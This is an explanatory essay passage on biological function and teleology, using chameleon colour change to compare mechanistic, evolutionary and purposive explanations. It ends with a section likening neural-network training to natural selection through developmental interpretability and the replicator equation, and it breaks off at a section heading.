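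The problem with Cummins's account is that a part's function depends on which ability we choose to explain. If we want to explain how chameleons support a tourist industry, attracting photographers becomes a function of bright skin. Similarly, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, although they are not *for* making rain. Cummins replied that some analyses are much more interesting than others, especially when the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the parts have a complex organisation. An analysis of colour change does well on all three counts, while an analysis of attracting photographers does badly because there is little left to analyse once we know that the skin is bright. But attracting photographers still counts as a function of the skin on this account, even if an uninteresting one, rather than a mere effect.

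One could limit the theory to abilities that help an animal survive and reproduce. Millikan thinks biologists usually have these abilities in mind. Cummins rejected the limit, arguing that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, biologists would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly.

### A chameleon that cannot turn yellow

Cummins's theory has trouble with malfunction, because it requires that a part be able to perform its function. Suppose a mutation locks a male chameleon's crystals in place, so that he stays green in front of every rival. It is natural to say that his skin is failing to do what it is for. But on Cummins's theory, the skin can't turn yellow, so that isn't its function and it isn't failing at anything. On a selected-effects theory, turning yellow is still its function, because he inherited his skin from males whose displays worked. Millikan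 gives the similar cases of a diseased heart, which is still for pumping, and a defective can opener that won't open a can however hard one forces it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises two replies from defenders of causal-role theories. Paul Sheldon Davies argues that biology can do without the concept of malfunction. A biologist could describe how this male's crystals differ from other males' and what he loses as a result, without adding that anything has gone wrong. Others, including Boorse and Craver, treat abnormal functioning as statistical. On this view, the male's crystals function abnormally because most adult males can turn yellow and he can't.

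The statistical reply has trouble with common defects. If a disease locked the crystals of nine males in ten, it would count the healthy tenth as abnormal. Averaging over many generations would avoid this result, but would make function depend on history again. Defining normal conditions as average surroundings also fails. Millikan imagines tossing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. Outer space would then count as normal conditions for mice, and Amos's main remaining disposition under those conditions would be to explode.

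The cases of malfunction and the duplicate do not show that one theory is right and the other useless. Millikan distinguishes what a thing's function *is* from what it functions *as*. A rock can function as a paperweight, although that is not its function. Similarly, the duplicate's yellow skin functions as a signal, although signalling is not its function. The male with locked crystals has skin that is for signalling, but it does not function as a signal.

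### Parts that maintain what maintains them

Organisational accounts try to base functions on how a living thing works now, while still explaining why its parts are there. As Capraru describes these accounts, a trait's function is an effect that helps the system containing it to persist, where the system's persistence in turn maintains the trait. Camouflage helps to keep a chameleon alive, and a living chameleon supplies its skin cells with food and oxygen. The duplicate's heart would have a function as soon as it began keeping the duplicate alive.

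Lucky benefits are harder to exclude. If photographs of a bright male led someone to protect his forest, his colours would have helped to keep him alive, and so to preserve the skin that produces them. A defender of the account would have to add that the benefit must come through the animal's own organisation.

Reproduction is the usual test case for organisational accounts, because a sperm cell does nothing to maintain the body that made it. Courtship colours raise the same problem, since they may help a male to mate while making him more likely to be eaten. A defender can count such traits as functional by extending the system to include the next generation. But Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2015 that organisational accounts can explain functions that cross generations only by turning into selected-effects theories. Capraru, who favours a historical theory, adds the example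 of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps it spread. The change seems to have a function, but it doesn't help to maintain the mouse or the combination of mouse and parasite.

### Millikan's chameleon, step by step

A further puzzle for selected-effects theories is how a chameleon's skin could be supposed to turn a colour that no ancestor ever turned, if functions come from what ancestors did. Millikan has used this example since 1984, assuming that the function is camouflage. She describes a mechanism that rearranges pigment. Hue in panther chameleons depends more on crystals than on pigment, but this does not affect the argument.

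Millikan first describes the function in general terms. An adding machine that shows 237 one minute and 257,000 the next is doing the same thing both times, which is adding the numbers it receives. Likewise, the chameleon's mechanism has the single function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, rather than separate functions of making green skin and making brown skin. Millikan calls this a *relational* function because the mechanism is supposed to produce a relation between skin and background. Just as a carver makes a spoon without making the wood, the mechanism produces this relation by changing only the skin.

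When a chameleon is on a green leaf, its colour-changing mechanism is supposed to turn its skin green. This is an *adapted* function, meaning one adjusted to present circumstances. "Adapted" here does not refer to evolutionary adaptation. The function lasts only as long as those circumstances, so when the animal walks on to a brown branch, the mechanism is supposed to turn its skin brown.

If the chameleon then sits on a turquoise tarpaulin, the mechanism is supposed to turn its skin turquoise, even though none of its ancestors ever met such a surface or turned that colour. This adapted function is new, but it follows from an old relational function and a new background, just as an adding machine can produce a sum nobody has asked for before.

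When a chameleon on a leaf turns green, its colour has a *derived* function, which comes from the function of the mechanism that produced it and not from the colour itself. The mechanism matches the skin to its surroundings in order to hide the chameleon from predators, so the green skin is also for hiding the chameleon.

Roloff explains that a product takes on only those functions that its maker performs *by* making it. If the same mechanism also darkened the skin to absorb heat on cold mornings, the green colour on the leaf would not acquire the function of warming the chameleon, because hiding and warming would be separate functions for different occasions. A product can also have a derived function even if it was made slightly wrong. Skin that comes out too yellow to match the leaf is still supposed to hide the animal, though it does so badly.

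The example assumes that chameleons have a general mechanism for matching. Millikan notes that if an adding machine worked by looking up every answer in a huge table, there would be no general description of how it adds. A chameleon might similarly have a short list of responses, such as green on leaves and brown on bark. The common chameleons that matched only the green and brown bushes may have such a list, or they may have a general mechanism but skin that can't produce every colour. An experimenter could try to find out which by testing them on a series of shades between green and brown. The skin should change gradually if the mechanism is general, and jump from one colour to the other if there is only a list. If there is only a list, turning turquoise on the tarpaulin is not one of the mechanism's functions.

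### If the function is signalling

Roloff assumes only for illustration that matching the background is a function of the mechanism, and notes that the real function may be partly or wholly social signalling. Millikan's analysis would keep the same structure if the function were signalling, but it would no longer refer to the background. In male veiled chameleons, brighter stripes go with a greater readiness to approach a rival, so the relevant relation might be between a male's brightness and his readiness to fight.

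| | If the function is matching | If the function is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function | Make the skin match the background | Make the skin as bright as the male is ready to fight |
| Present circumstances | He is on a green leaf | He is very ready to fight the rival in front of him |
| Adapted function | Turn the skin green | Turn the skin fully bright |
| Derived function of the colour | Hide him from predators | Make the rival retreat |
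| Example of failure | He stays brown | He stays dull |

The two columns differ on what counts as a mistake. A male who turns bright yellow on a green leaf has failed to match his background but may have signalled successfully. If the function is signalling, a new surface does not give the mechanism a new function, because the surface is irrelevant to the signal. A signal can also fail when nothing in the chameleon is broken. When a veiled chameleon brightens at Ligon's robot, his display cannot frighten it, because the robot is not a real rival of the kind his ancestors' displays needed in order to succeed.

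If the mechanism has both functions, they can conflict. In a male on a leaf with a rival in view, it would have one adapted function of turning him green and another of turning him bright. Millikan's theory allows for this but doesn't predict which colour he will turn.

### Functions acquired within a lifetime

A chameleon's new colour gets its function from the mechanism that produces it, which selection shaped long ago. Animals also acquire new traits through processes inside the body that resemble selection. When an animal learns by reward, the brain connections that led to the reward grow stronger, while others may weaken or disappear. The surviving connections are not copies of earlier ones, so on the traditional theory they have no selection history of their own.

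On Justin Garson's generalised selected-effects theory, as Roloff sets it out, a thing can acquire a function because it lasted while others in the same population did not, as long as it lasted because of some effect it had. It need not reproduce, which also matters for neural networks, whose weights are adjusted by training. Suppose a young male chameleon tries out different displays, and only the brain connections behind the displays that drive off rivals survive. On Garson's theory, these connections have the function of driving off rivals, even if no chameleon ever had them before. Garson mainly argues that the reasons for accepting selected-effects theories apply equally to this kind of selection, so requiring reproduction would be arbitrary.

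Critics worry that the theory gives functions to too many things. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but hardness is not *for* anything. Garson can reply that the rocks don't form a population in the relevant sense. He then has to say what makes a group of things a population, and show that brain connections form one. Roloff considers this the hardest part of the case for the theory.

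Garson accepts that Millikan's derived functions could cover learned traits. If selection favoured a mechanism for learning whatever brings rewards, the connections it strengthens derive their function from it. But he finds this clumsy, because it denies functions to things that are not copies and then lets them back in through a second definition. Roloff replies that there is no second definition. Anyone who accepts that the chameleon's mechanism is for matching its background must also accept that, on a green leaf, it is for turning the skin green, since this adds only a fact about where the chameleon is. Garson needs the same step. If a connection survived because it fitted each display to the size of the rival, it would also have a relational function, with a different adapted function for each rival.

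The dispute matters to philosophers who try to explain what a thought is about by the functions of the brain mechanisms behind it. Garson argues that Millikan's approach is too limited to explain how we can think about things our ancestors never had to deal with, such as microwave ovens. He compares it to the honeybee's dance, which can indicate new locations of nectar but can't be about anything else. Roloff answers that the bee's mechanism is unusually narrow. A human mechanism for forming concepts could have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just encountered, including a microwave oven.

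Garson and David Papineau also describe a case that they think only the generalised theory can explain. Normally an unexpected reward makes the brain release dopamine, which strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine whether or not the animal has gained anything, and so strengthen the connections that led it to take the drug. Garson and Papineau argue that these connections acquire the function of making the animal seek the drug. They don't think the ordinary learning mechanism can give the connections a function, because the drug bypasses its normal operation.

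Roloff replies that Millikan's theory does not require the mechanism to work normally. A product needs only to arise in roughly the way such products arose when the mechanism worked as it should. Here dopamine strengthens the connections in the usual way, and only the cause of its release is unusual. This shows that the connections can have derived functions, although one could dispute whether the process is similar enough to count as "roughly" the same. Roloff does not claim to have refuted Garson's theory, and the connections could have functions of both kinds.

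The two theories might still have different implications for the drug habit. On Garson's theory, a habit that gets the animal more of the drug performs its function. On Millikan's, the habit presumably also has the function of securing the kind of benefit for which reward learning evolved. If the drug does the animal no good, the habit fails to perform this second function, even if it reliably leads to another dose.

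## Whether the three explanations compete

If the movement of crystals is enough to turn a male panther chameleon yellow, explanations that cite his rival or his ancestors may seem unnecessary. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended a general principle behind this worry, explanatory exclusion, which holds that an event cannot have more than one complete and independent explanation. Anyone who accepts this principle and thinks the crystals explain the colour completely has to drop the other two explanations or show how they depend on the crystals.

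The table compares the three for a male who turns from green to yellow in front of a rival.

| | Mechanistic | Evolutionary | Teleological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does his skin turn yellow? | How did males come to have skin that does this? | What is turning yellow for? |
| Contrast | Yellow now rather than green, as he was minutes ago | Males that can turn yellow rather than males that can't | Turning yellow at a rival rather than staying green |
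| Answer | Crystals in the upper iridophores move apart and reflect longer wavelengths | Males with better displays left more offspring | It signals to the rival |
| What would refute it | The skin turns yellow while the crystals stay where they are | Better displays never helped males to reproduce | Rivals react in the same way whether he is yellow or green |
| What it lets us predict or change | Which drugs or nerve injuries would keep him green | How displays should change over generations if predators disappear | How he should react to a new rival, or to a convincing model of one |
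| What it leaves unanswered | Why a rival sets off the change and a snake does not | How the crystals move | How he does it, and whether his ancestors' displays had the same use |

Evidence against one explanation often doesn't affect the others. Until 2015 most biologists wrongly attributed the change of hue to moving pigment. When Teyssier and colleagues traced it to the crystals, nobody had to revise the claim that males change colour to signal. Likewise, if rivals turned out to ignore yellow skin, the crystals moving apart would still explain the change of hue.

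The answers also suggest different ways to intervene. A keeper who wants a greener male this afternoon could put the rival out of sight, or in principle give the male a drug that acts on his skin. A breeder could breed from the dullest males for many generations, which would not change this male but might change his descendants.

The evidence for the three explanations is uneven. Researchers tested the crystals in panther chameleons, but the best evidence about selection comes from dwarf chameleons, and the paint experiments used veiled chameleons. Two of the explanations therefore assume that panther chameleons resemble their relatives.

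### The same end with different skin

Octopuses and squid also change colour to hide and to signal, but their skin works differently. Each pigment cell contains an elastic bag of colour with muscles around it. Nerves from the brain make the muscles contract, which stretches the bag into a wide disc. When the muscles relax, the bag shrinks back to a dot. The change takes less than a second, whereas a panther chameleon needs a couple of minutes.

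An octopus that darkens on a dark rock and a flap-necked chameleon that darkens on black paper may both be hiding from predators, although their skins have little in common. The last common ancestor of octopuses and chameleons lived more than 500 million years ago and almost certainly had neither kind of skin, so rapid colour change must have evolved at least twice.

The mechanism of a colour change also doesn't determine its purpose. A chameleon probably darkens by spreading the same dark pigment whether it is giving in to a rival, hiding or warming up, so following the pigment would not show which of these it was doing.

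Thompson explains why we can identify a thing's purpose without knowing the mechanism behind it. On Wright's analysis, a thing with a purpose has to be there because of what it tends to bring about, but it does not matter what underlies that tendency. We can work out that certain antibodies are in the blood to protect against flu without knowing whether they come from a vaccine that somebody chose to have or from an immune system that evolved to make them. Thompson makes a similar point about causes at different levels. Economists can explain inflation by an increase in the money supply without first describing the molecules in the banknotes.

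This shows that a person can *give* a teleological explanation without knowing the mechanism, but not that the explanation would hold whatever the mechanism turned out to be.

### How the explanations constrain one another

Suppose someone proposes that a panther chameleon turns yellow to startle a hawk in mid-dive. The skin takes minutes to change colour and the dive takes seconds, which rules out the proposal without any need to test how hawks react. An octopus could startle an attacker this way, because its skin changes colour fast enough.

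The speed of a colour change can also limit a use, such as camouflage, without ruling it out. The flap-necked chameleons on yellow paper took about 20 minutes to come one just noticeable difference closer to its hue. At that rate, a chameleon that stopped on a yellow surface for five minutes would come about a quarter of one such difference closer, which would seldom make it harder for a bird to see. Matching yellow could help a chameleon that sits still for 20 minutes or more, but would do little for one that keeps walking.

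A proposed evolutionary history fails if the trait never had the effect that the history relies on. If birds had never avoided yellow chameleons, selection could not have favoured yellow skin as a warning to birds, however useful a warning would have been. The effect must also have come early enough to help the trait spread. If the first chameleons that could change colour did not yet signal by doing so, signalling cannot explain why that modest ability spread, though it may explain why later chameleons developed more dramatic changes.

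Researchers can also learn something about mechanism from purpose. If a male turns yellow to influence a rival, something in him has to detect the rival, so the mechanism should involve his eyes and brain. If his skin turned yellow at noon every day, whether or not another male was there, that would be evidence against the claim that he is signalling.

In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) recommend purposes as a source of hypotheses, because if a structure is for something, it should have properties that researchers can look for. They also warn that a wrong guess about a purpose can mislead people for a long time. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and this hid how much the workers collectively control her.

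The three explanations are therefore independent only in a limited sense. Nobody can work out one from another alone, but many combinations of mechanism, history and purpose are impossible.

### Whether individuals shape selection

Mayr's division between proximate and ultimate causes suggests that influence goes only one way. Selection builds a program into the species, and the program then runs in the individual. In 2011, the biologist Kevin Laland and colleagues objected that causes in the individual also shape selection. In their example, a peahen's choice of mate is a proximate cause, since it depends on her eyes and brain. But such choices also give males with impressive tails more offspring, and the tails and the preferences evolve together. Laland and colleagues called this reciprocal causation, and argued that Mayr's division makes it hard to see.

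Chameleons' behaviour can similarly affect selection on their colour change. Male veiled chameleons that win a contest are less aggressive towards losers that darken quickly. This restraint is part of how living winners behave, and it also helps make quick darkening advantageous to losers. A chameleon that moves to a perch it can match may affect selection too, because being unable to match its old perch then does it less harm.

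Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton replied in 2013 that standard evolutionary theory already accounted for this kind of feedback, and that Laland and colleagues relied on Mayr's distinction to describe it. The reply seems right about the questions, since "Why did this winner hold back?" and "Why did quick darkening spread?" remain different even though winners appear in both answers. Laland and colleagues' objection is stronger against Mayr's picture of biology as two largely separate fields, because a biologist who never studied how winners behave would miss one source of the selection on losers.

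### Whether biology can do without purpose

Few biologists doubt that chameleons have mechanisms and a history of selection, but some people would drop explanations that appeal to purpose. The philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Daniel Dennett argued about this in an exchange of letters. They agreed that everything in nature has natural causes and that nobody designed living things.

Rosenberg holds that Darwin explained purpose away. If brighter males left more offspring, and living males inherited their skin from them, then "in order to signal" adds nothing to the explanation, and we should prefer the simpler theory. He accepts that talk of purposes used to be helpful, but thinks science now has better tools. He challenges anyone who disagrees to say how natural selection turns reasons into causes.

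Dennett replies that there were reasons long before anyone could think about them. The reason a losing chameleon darkens is that winners then attack it less, and neither animal needs to know this. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". Much later, humans began to put reasons into words, and a reason could then affect behaviour when one person told it to another. For example, a parent can persuade a child to eat an apple by saying that apples are healthy. Likewise, a keeper who has read why losing males darken might move a dark male to another cage.

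This is a good answer to Rosenberg about the keeper, who acts on a reason he has read. It is weaker about the chameleon, because Rosenberg can describe what happened without using the word "reason". Many earlier winners held back from dark rivals, and some of those rivals bred as a result.

Dennett argues that purposes are patterns, which are real enough if they let an observer with limited time make good predictions. His "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Rosenberg could object that a useful pattern may still be something we read into the world. Dennett points out that an arbitrary reading is hard to come up with when it has to fit a lot of material. Composing a crossword with two different solutions takes great skill, and producing two equally good translation programs that disagreed about what people mean would be vastly harder. So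 anyone who finds one sensible reading of a long coded message has almost certainly found the right one.

The same reasoning gives some support to claims about a chameleon's purposes, though less than it gives to translations. A chameleon that darkens could be giving in, hiding or warming up. Far fewer purposes fit if the darkening follows a lost contest and seems to protect a male only when he also stops advancing. But there is far less recorded chameleon behaviour than there is human language to translate, and two purposes may fit that behaviour equally well until someone thinks of an experiment to separate them.

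One can also accept Rosenberg's account of selection without accepting his conclusion. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, described natural selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things, but held that teleological explanations are indispensable in biology. On this view, explaining how purposes arose through selection does not show that there are no purposes, just as explaining how eyes arose does not show that there are no eyes.

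### Whether organisms are agents

Some philosophers and biologists give purpose a larger role in explanation than Dennett does. They hold that organisms are agents, and that an organism's goals explain its behaviour in their own right and are more than a convenient summary of mechanisms or past selection.

Denis Walsh argues for this in *Mechanism and purpose* (2012), starting with mechanistic explanation. He says a good mechanistic explanation needs an invariance relation, meaning a dependence that holds across a range of conditions, and a description that makes the dependence intelligible. In the chameleon, wider spacing between the crystals goes with longer wavelengths over a range of spacings, and the optics of the lattice show how the spacing produces the wavelengths. Walsh argues that a teleological explanation has the same two ingredients, except that the dependence holds between a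 goal and the means to it. Dwarf chameleons could be an example, since they match their background more closely in front of a bird than in front of a snake. If the goal is to avoid detection, the closeness of the match varies with what that goal requires, and the description shows how matching helps.

Walsh concludes that both explanations are complete, that neither can replace the other without losing something, and that Kim's principle is therefore false. The claim about loss is plausible, because a record of what every skin cell did in front of each predator would leave out the fact that the different responses all made the animal harder to detect. The case against Kim is less secure, because his principle rules out having two explanations only when both are complete *and independent*. A chameleon's goal, if it has one, can affect its colour only through its eyes, brain and skin. If that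 makes the teleological explanation depend on the mechanistic one, both can be true without contradicting Kim's principle. Bourrat and Barron make a related criticism of another of Walsh's texts, arguing that he shows that goals and physical mechanisms are compatible, but not that explanations by goals are irreducible.

Fulda argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that a scientific account of agency has to find a place for it among natural causes and show that biological explanations cannot do without it. DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025) that such accounts fail. They say an organism's capacity for goal-directed behaviour explains nothing by itself, because that capacity is what needs explaining. Natural selection explains why the capacity exists, and feedback mechanisms explain how it works. Humans are an exception because they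 can set new goals, such as winning a game, that have nothing directly to do with reproduction.

Their main complaint is that goals are too easy to attribute. Someone can say that a stem cell's goal was to specialise if it specialises, or to die if it dies. They cite Okasha for the point that many different goals fit a process's actual behaviour. Requiring plasticity and persistence does not solve the problem, because animals reliably reach death from many starting points, yet biologists learn nothing by calling death the animals' goal.

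Biologists also can't tell whether a trait is adaptive by whether it looks good for the animal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and soon die, while males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. To find out whether the frantic mating is adaptive, a biologist has to study how selection acts on it, by counting offspring.

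DiFrisco and Gawne also discuss mistakes, such as insects laying their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they take the shiny surface for water. Selection favoured a response to shiny surfaces when such surfaces were nearly always water, and the surroundings have since changed. The wasted eggs therefore don't show that the insects have a goal that selection did not give them. The same account fits the veiled chameleons that displayed at Ligon's robot.

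They also object to the idea that the organism "as a whole" controls its parts. To test it, an experimenter would have to change the whole animal without changing any part of it, which is impossible. In practice, researchers study mechanisms by changing a part or a property, such as a nerve or the temperature.

The charge of circularity is fair when someone names the goal only after seeing the result. It is weaker for chameleons, because we can use a claim about purpose to predict what they will do in new conditions, as with the veiled chameleons that almost never tried to hide in open habitats. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that such a claim is an ordinary hypothesis about adaptation and that the word "goal" adds nothing to it. Still, the claim is useful because a researcher can derive and test the prediction without knowing which ancestors bred more or why. This does not mean that chameleons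 have a power of agency beyond their mechanisms.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that it would be bold to claim that mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain agency, and that such a claim needs strong evidence. He objects that DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target". They do say that they are criticising one of several concepts of agency, but the dispute continues. Quanta Magazine (July 2026) reported DiFrisco's view that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour, and that applying it to all of biology risks crediting every living thing with a hidden self-awareness.

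Bourrat and Barron take a position in between. Their rough test for whether something is a candidate for having goals is whether it can maintain itself and reproduce when put down at random in its normal surroundings. A chameleon passes, but a patch of its skin fails because it would die unless a surgeon connected it to a blood supply. It can still be useful to say "the skin is for signalling", just as "the heart is for pumping blood" can stand in for a mechanistic account that would fill a book. Bourrat and Barron think such statements are shorthand for facts about mechanisms, at least in principle. They deliberately leave open whether a chameleon really has goals, so their test does not settle the argument between Walsh and his critics, but it does give biologists a reason to attribute goals to the animal and not to its iridophores.

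### Why people confuse the questions

Most people who ask why a chameleon changes colour don't know of these disputes, but they have firm intuitions about which answers make sense. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, investigated those intuitions in five experiments. They began with Wright's proposal that a thing's function explains it only if the thing is there because of that function. Participants' judgements largely matched this proposal. They accepted an explanation by purpose only when the function had helped to cause the thing being explained.

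Some participants, however, rejected explanations even when the function had played a causal role, and a second experiment showed that they had not simply misunderstood the stories. The remaining experiments identified a further condition, that the function must have had its effect through a general process that follows a predictable pattern. This might explain why Boorse's leaking hose seems odd. The leak persists because of its effect, but only through a single accident and not in the way leaks usually come about. Natural selection and deliberate design, in contrast, are general processes.

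Lombrozo and Carey suggest that people want explanations they can "export", meaning ones that identify information likely to help with later predictions and interventions. Their experiments tested which explanations people accept, not whether those explanations are true. Few people can check a trait's evolutionary history before deciding whether a purpose explains it, so they must rely on something easier to check.

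In *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo think people evaluating such explanations look at how well a trait's form suits the proposed use. The aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar, has a very long, thin middle finger that it uses to pull grubs out of logs. According to a local legend, it uses the finger to cut the arteries of sleeping people. Both stories are easy to believe because a long, thin finger would suit either job. In five studies with 852 participants, Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were more likely to accept scientifically unwarranted explanations when the fit was good. Fit is a reasonable clue because a close match between form and use seldom arises by chance. It can still mislead, since noses hold up glasses very well but did not evolve to do so.

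Green skin obviously helps a lizard hide on a green leaf, which may be partly why so many people think chameleons change colour only to hide. It is much less obvious that yellow skin helps threaten a rival, because one has to know how rivals react to it.

Liquin and Lombrozo also found that people relied less on mechanistic considerations when they had information about function. They describe earlier work in which people prompted to think about functions overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms even more than usual. Someone who learns that a chameleon turns yellow to signal may therefore feel that they know how it turns yellow.

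Young children accept purposes as explanations for a very wide range of things. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen showed schoolchildren a pointy rock and asked whether it was pointy because bits of stuff had piled up on it or because being pointy kept animals from sitting on it. The children tended to choose the second answer. Adults, including professional physical scientists, usually reject such answers but accept more of them when they have to respond quickly. Kelemen suggests that we first learn about purposes from what people do deliberately and then extend the idea to everything else. In support, Lombrozo and Carey report her finding that children tend to give purposes to the same things they think somebody made. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show which belief comes first.

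Kampourakis argues that the trouble with students' explanations of evolution is the assumption of design behind them, not the language of purpose. Suppose one student writes that chameleons change colour in order to hide because nature gave them what they needed, and another writes that they do it in order to hide because ancestors that hid better left more young. Both may be wrong about hiding, but only the first has misunderstood how evolution works. A teacher who crossed out "in order to" would correct both students for the same phrase, while one who asked how chameleons came to have the ability would find out which student needed help.

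## Explaining an artificial agent by its training

One way to explain what an artificial agent does is to describe how training made it that way, by adjusting its weights many thousands of times before it was deployed. Such an explanation is partly like explaining a chameleon's colour change by its ancestors' success, and partly like explaining how a young male develops his adult skin.

### Tinbergen's questions, put to machines

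In *Machine behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers should study machines as ethologists study animals, and adapted Tinbergen's four questions for this purpose. Suppose a driverless car overtakes aggressively. The mechanism includes the car's sensors, its steering and the algorithm that determines when it overtakes. Development covers how the car came to drive this way, through its engineers' design choices, the examples they trained it on and its own experience. Function covers how the behaviour's effects on buyers or companies make such cars more or less common. Evolution covers the longer history of designs that engineers reuse, which can explain puzzling features. For example, early choices about microprocessors still influence modern computers.

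In this scheme, training counts as development, because it changes one network as growth and learning change one chameleon. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares studying a finished network to anatomy and studying its training to embryology.

But an embryo grows under the control of genes that selection has already shaped, whereas almost everything useful in a network, apart from its general layout, has to come from training. Training therefore produces some of what selection produced in the chameleon, which is why some researchers compare it with evolution instead.

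### What a training history can explain

Naomi Saphra, who studies language models (networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word), is a prominent defender of the evolutionary comparison. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she criticises researchers who explain a trained network without looking at how it developed. Her example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing it hospitality. The feeding looks the same whether the bird is being hospitable or being tricked, and people learned that it was being tricked only from an evolutionary account of the cuckoo.

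Similarly, some artificial neurons in networks that classify images respond strongly only to one class of image, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that a network performs better when researchers stop it from developing such neurons during training, which suggests that it doesn't need them to recognise cats. The neurons may be left over from an early stage of training, like the human tailbone.

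Timing can also provide evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear in the network at about the same time as the ability. Saphra and her colleagues studied a language model that fills in missing words, and found that it began to improve quickly at some difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure formed. But two things can appear together without one causing the other, and Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions. She also accepts that some claims can be made without studying the model's history, such as the claim that a certain neuron responds to a certain feature.

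As with the chameleon, the right history depends on the contrast in the question. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model gave a particular answer from why it developed the behaviour. "Which training examples caused this behaviour?" also has two meanings. It can be about how each example affected this particular model, given the order of the examples, or about what would change if engineers reshuffled them and trained a new model. Examples that come late in training have more influence, so the two answers can differ.

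Chance also affects behaviour, because networks trained on the same data can act differently in new situations if they started from different random weights. The data can then explain what these networks have in common, but not why one differs from the rest. To study such differences, researchers need several training runs and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Saphra says that companies rarely provide checkpoints for their models, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.

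Where researchers do have checkpoints, these can be useful for prediction. Biderman and colleagues report that a language model's own checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages the model would memorise from its training text. A developer who sees that a model is starting to memorise private information could therefore change the data before training ends.

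### One network instead of a population

This shows that a network's history matters, but not that the history is a kind of natural selection. Selection changes how common different variants are in a population, while gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, changes a single network and doesn't require any network to die or reproduce.

Some researchers do breed networks. Stanley, Clune and colleagues (2019) review neuroevolution, in which a population of networks becomes fitter over many generations through mutation and crossover (mixing the features of two parents). This is much closer to biological evolution, but it is not how networks are usually trained.

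Improvements also arise differently in evolution and in training. Mutations happen whether or not they would help, so selection could improve the chameleon's skin only after a helpful one happened to occur. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight should help, and makes it. But neither process has foresight. Both change the current design in small steps, so both can miss a better design that they could reach only by first making the current one worse.

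Training resembles selection more closely when an agent learns from reward than when a language model learns from existing text. The text contains the correct next word, so training can make that word more likely even if the model would almost never have produced it. Reward is a number that measures how well the agent did, so the agent usually has to try an action before training can make it more likely. Selection, likewise, can favour only variants that already exist.

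### An equation for both

The resemblance can be stated mathematically for one simple form of reward learning, called Cross learning, which Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025) set out in *From Pheromones to Policies*. The agent chooses among a fixed list of actions, each with a certain probability. After each choice, the probability *p* of the chosen action rises by learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*), and the probability of every other action falls by learning rate × reward × its own probability. The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of the steps.

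To find how an action's probability changes on average, we multiply each possible change by how often it happens and add up the results. The sum simplifies to:

expected change = learning rate × probability × (the action's reward − average reward)

The formula for one generation of selection in chameleons can be rearranged into almost the same form:

change in frequency = frequency × (the variant's fitness − mean fitness) ÷ mean fitness

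In each case, whatever does better than average becomes more common, at a rate that depends on how common it already is. Suppose an agent goes right 10 per cent of the time and left 90 per cent. Going right earns a reward of 1, going left earns 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The average reward is (0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.5), or 0.55. The table compares this agent with the earlier variant whose carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring.

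| | Selection among chameleons | Reward learning in one agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentage measures | Share of animals with the variant | Probability of going right |
| Starting value | 10% | 10% |
| Success against the average | 1.05 against 1.005 | 1 against 0.55 |
| Value after one step | 10.45% | 10.45% on average |

Biologists first used equations of this type for genes and behaviour in populations. In 1997, the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that Cross learning follows such an equation, the replicator equation, more closely as its steps become smaller. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how the same number can be read as the share of a population or the probability of an action. Vellinger and colleagues use both readings in a model of small worms that leave a scent wherever they feed. The share of worms at a patch of food changes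 in the same way as the probability that a single learner will choose that patch.

However, the equation describes behaviours becoming more or less common within one agent, not agents within a population. The nearest parallel in chameleons is therefore a young male learning which displays succeed, rather than the evolution of chameleon skin.

The equation also describes only the average. On a single trial, the agent in the example will probably go left, which lowers its probability of going right from 10 to 9.5 per cent. If it goes right, that probability rises to 19 per cent. Each time it goes left, it becomes less likely to try going right, which is the better action. With these numbers, there is about a one in eight chance that it never goes right and settles permanently on the worse action. Genetic drift can eliminate a useful variant in much the same way.

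Large networks follow the replicator equation less closely. They usually give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that adjusting these scores by the ordinary gradient method resembles the equation but doesn't quite reproduce it. Under this method, the change in an action's score is proportional to how likely the action already is, so a rare action's probability grows more slowly than the share of a rare variant with the same advantage would. A modified method, the natural gradient, reproduces the equation. Even then, a network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so a reward for jumping over one obstacle can change how the agent behaves somewhere else.

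### Whether training gives behaviour a function

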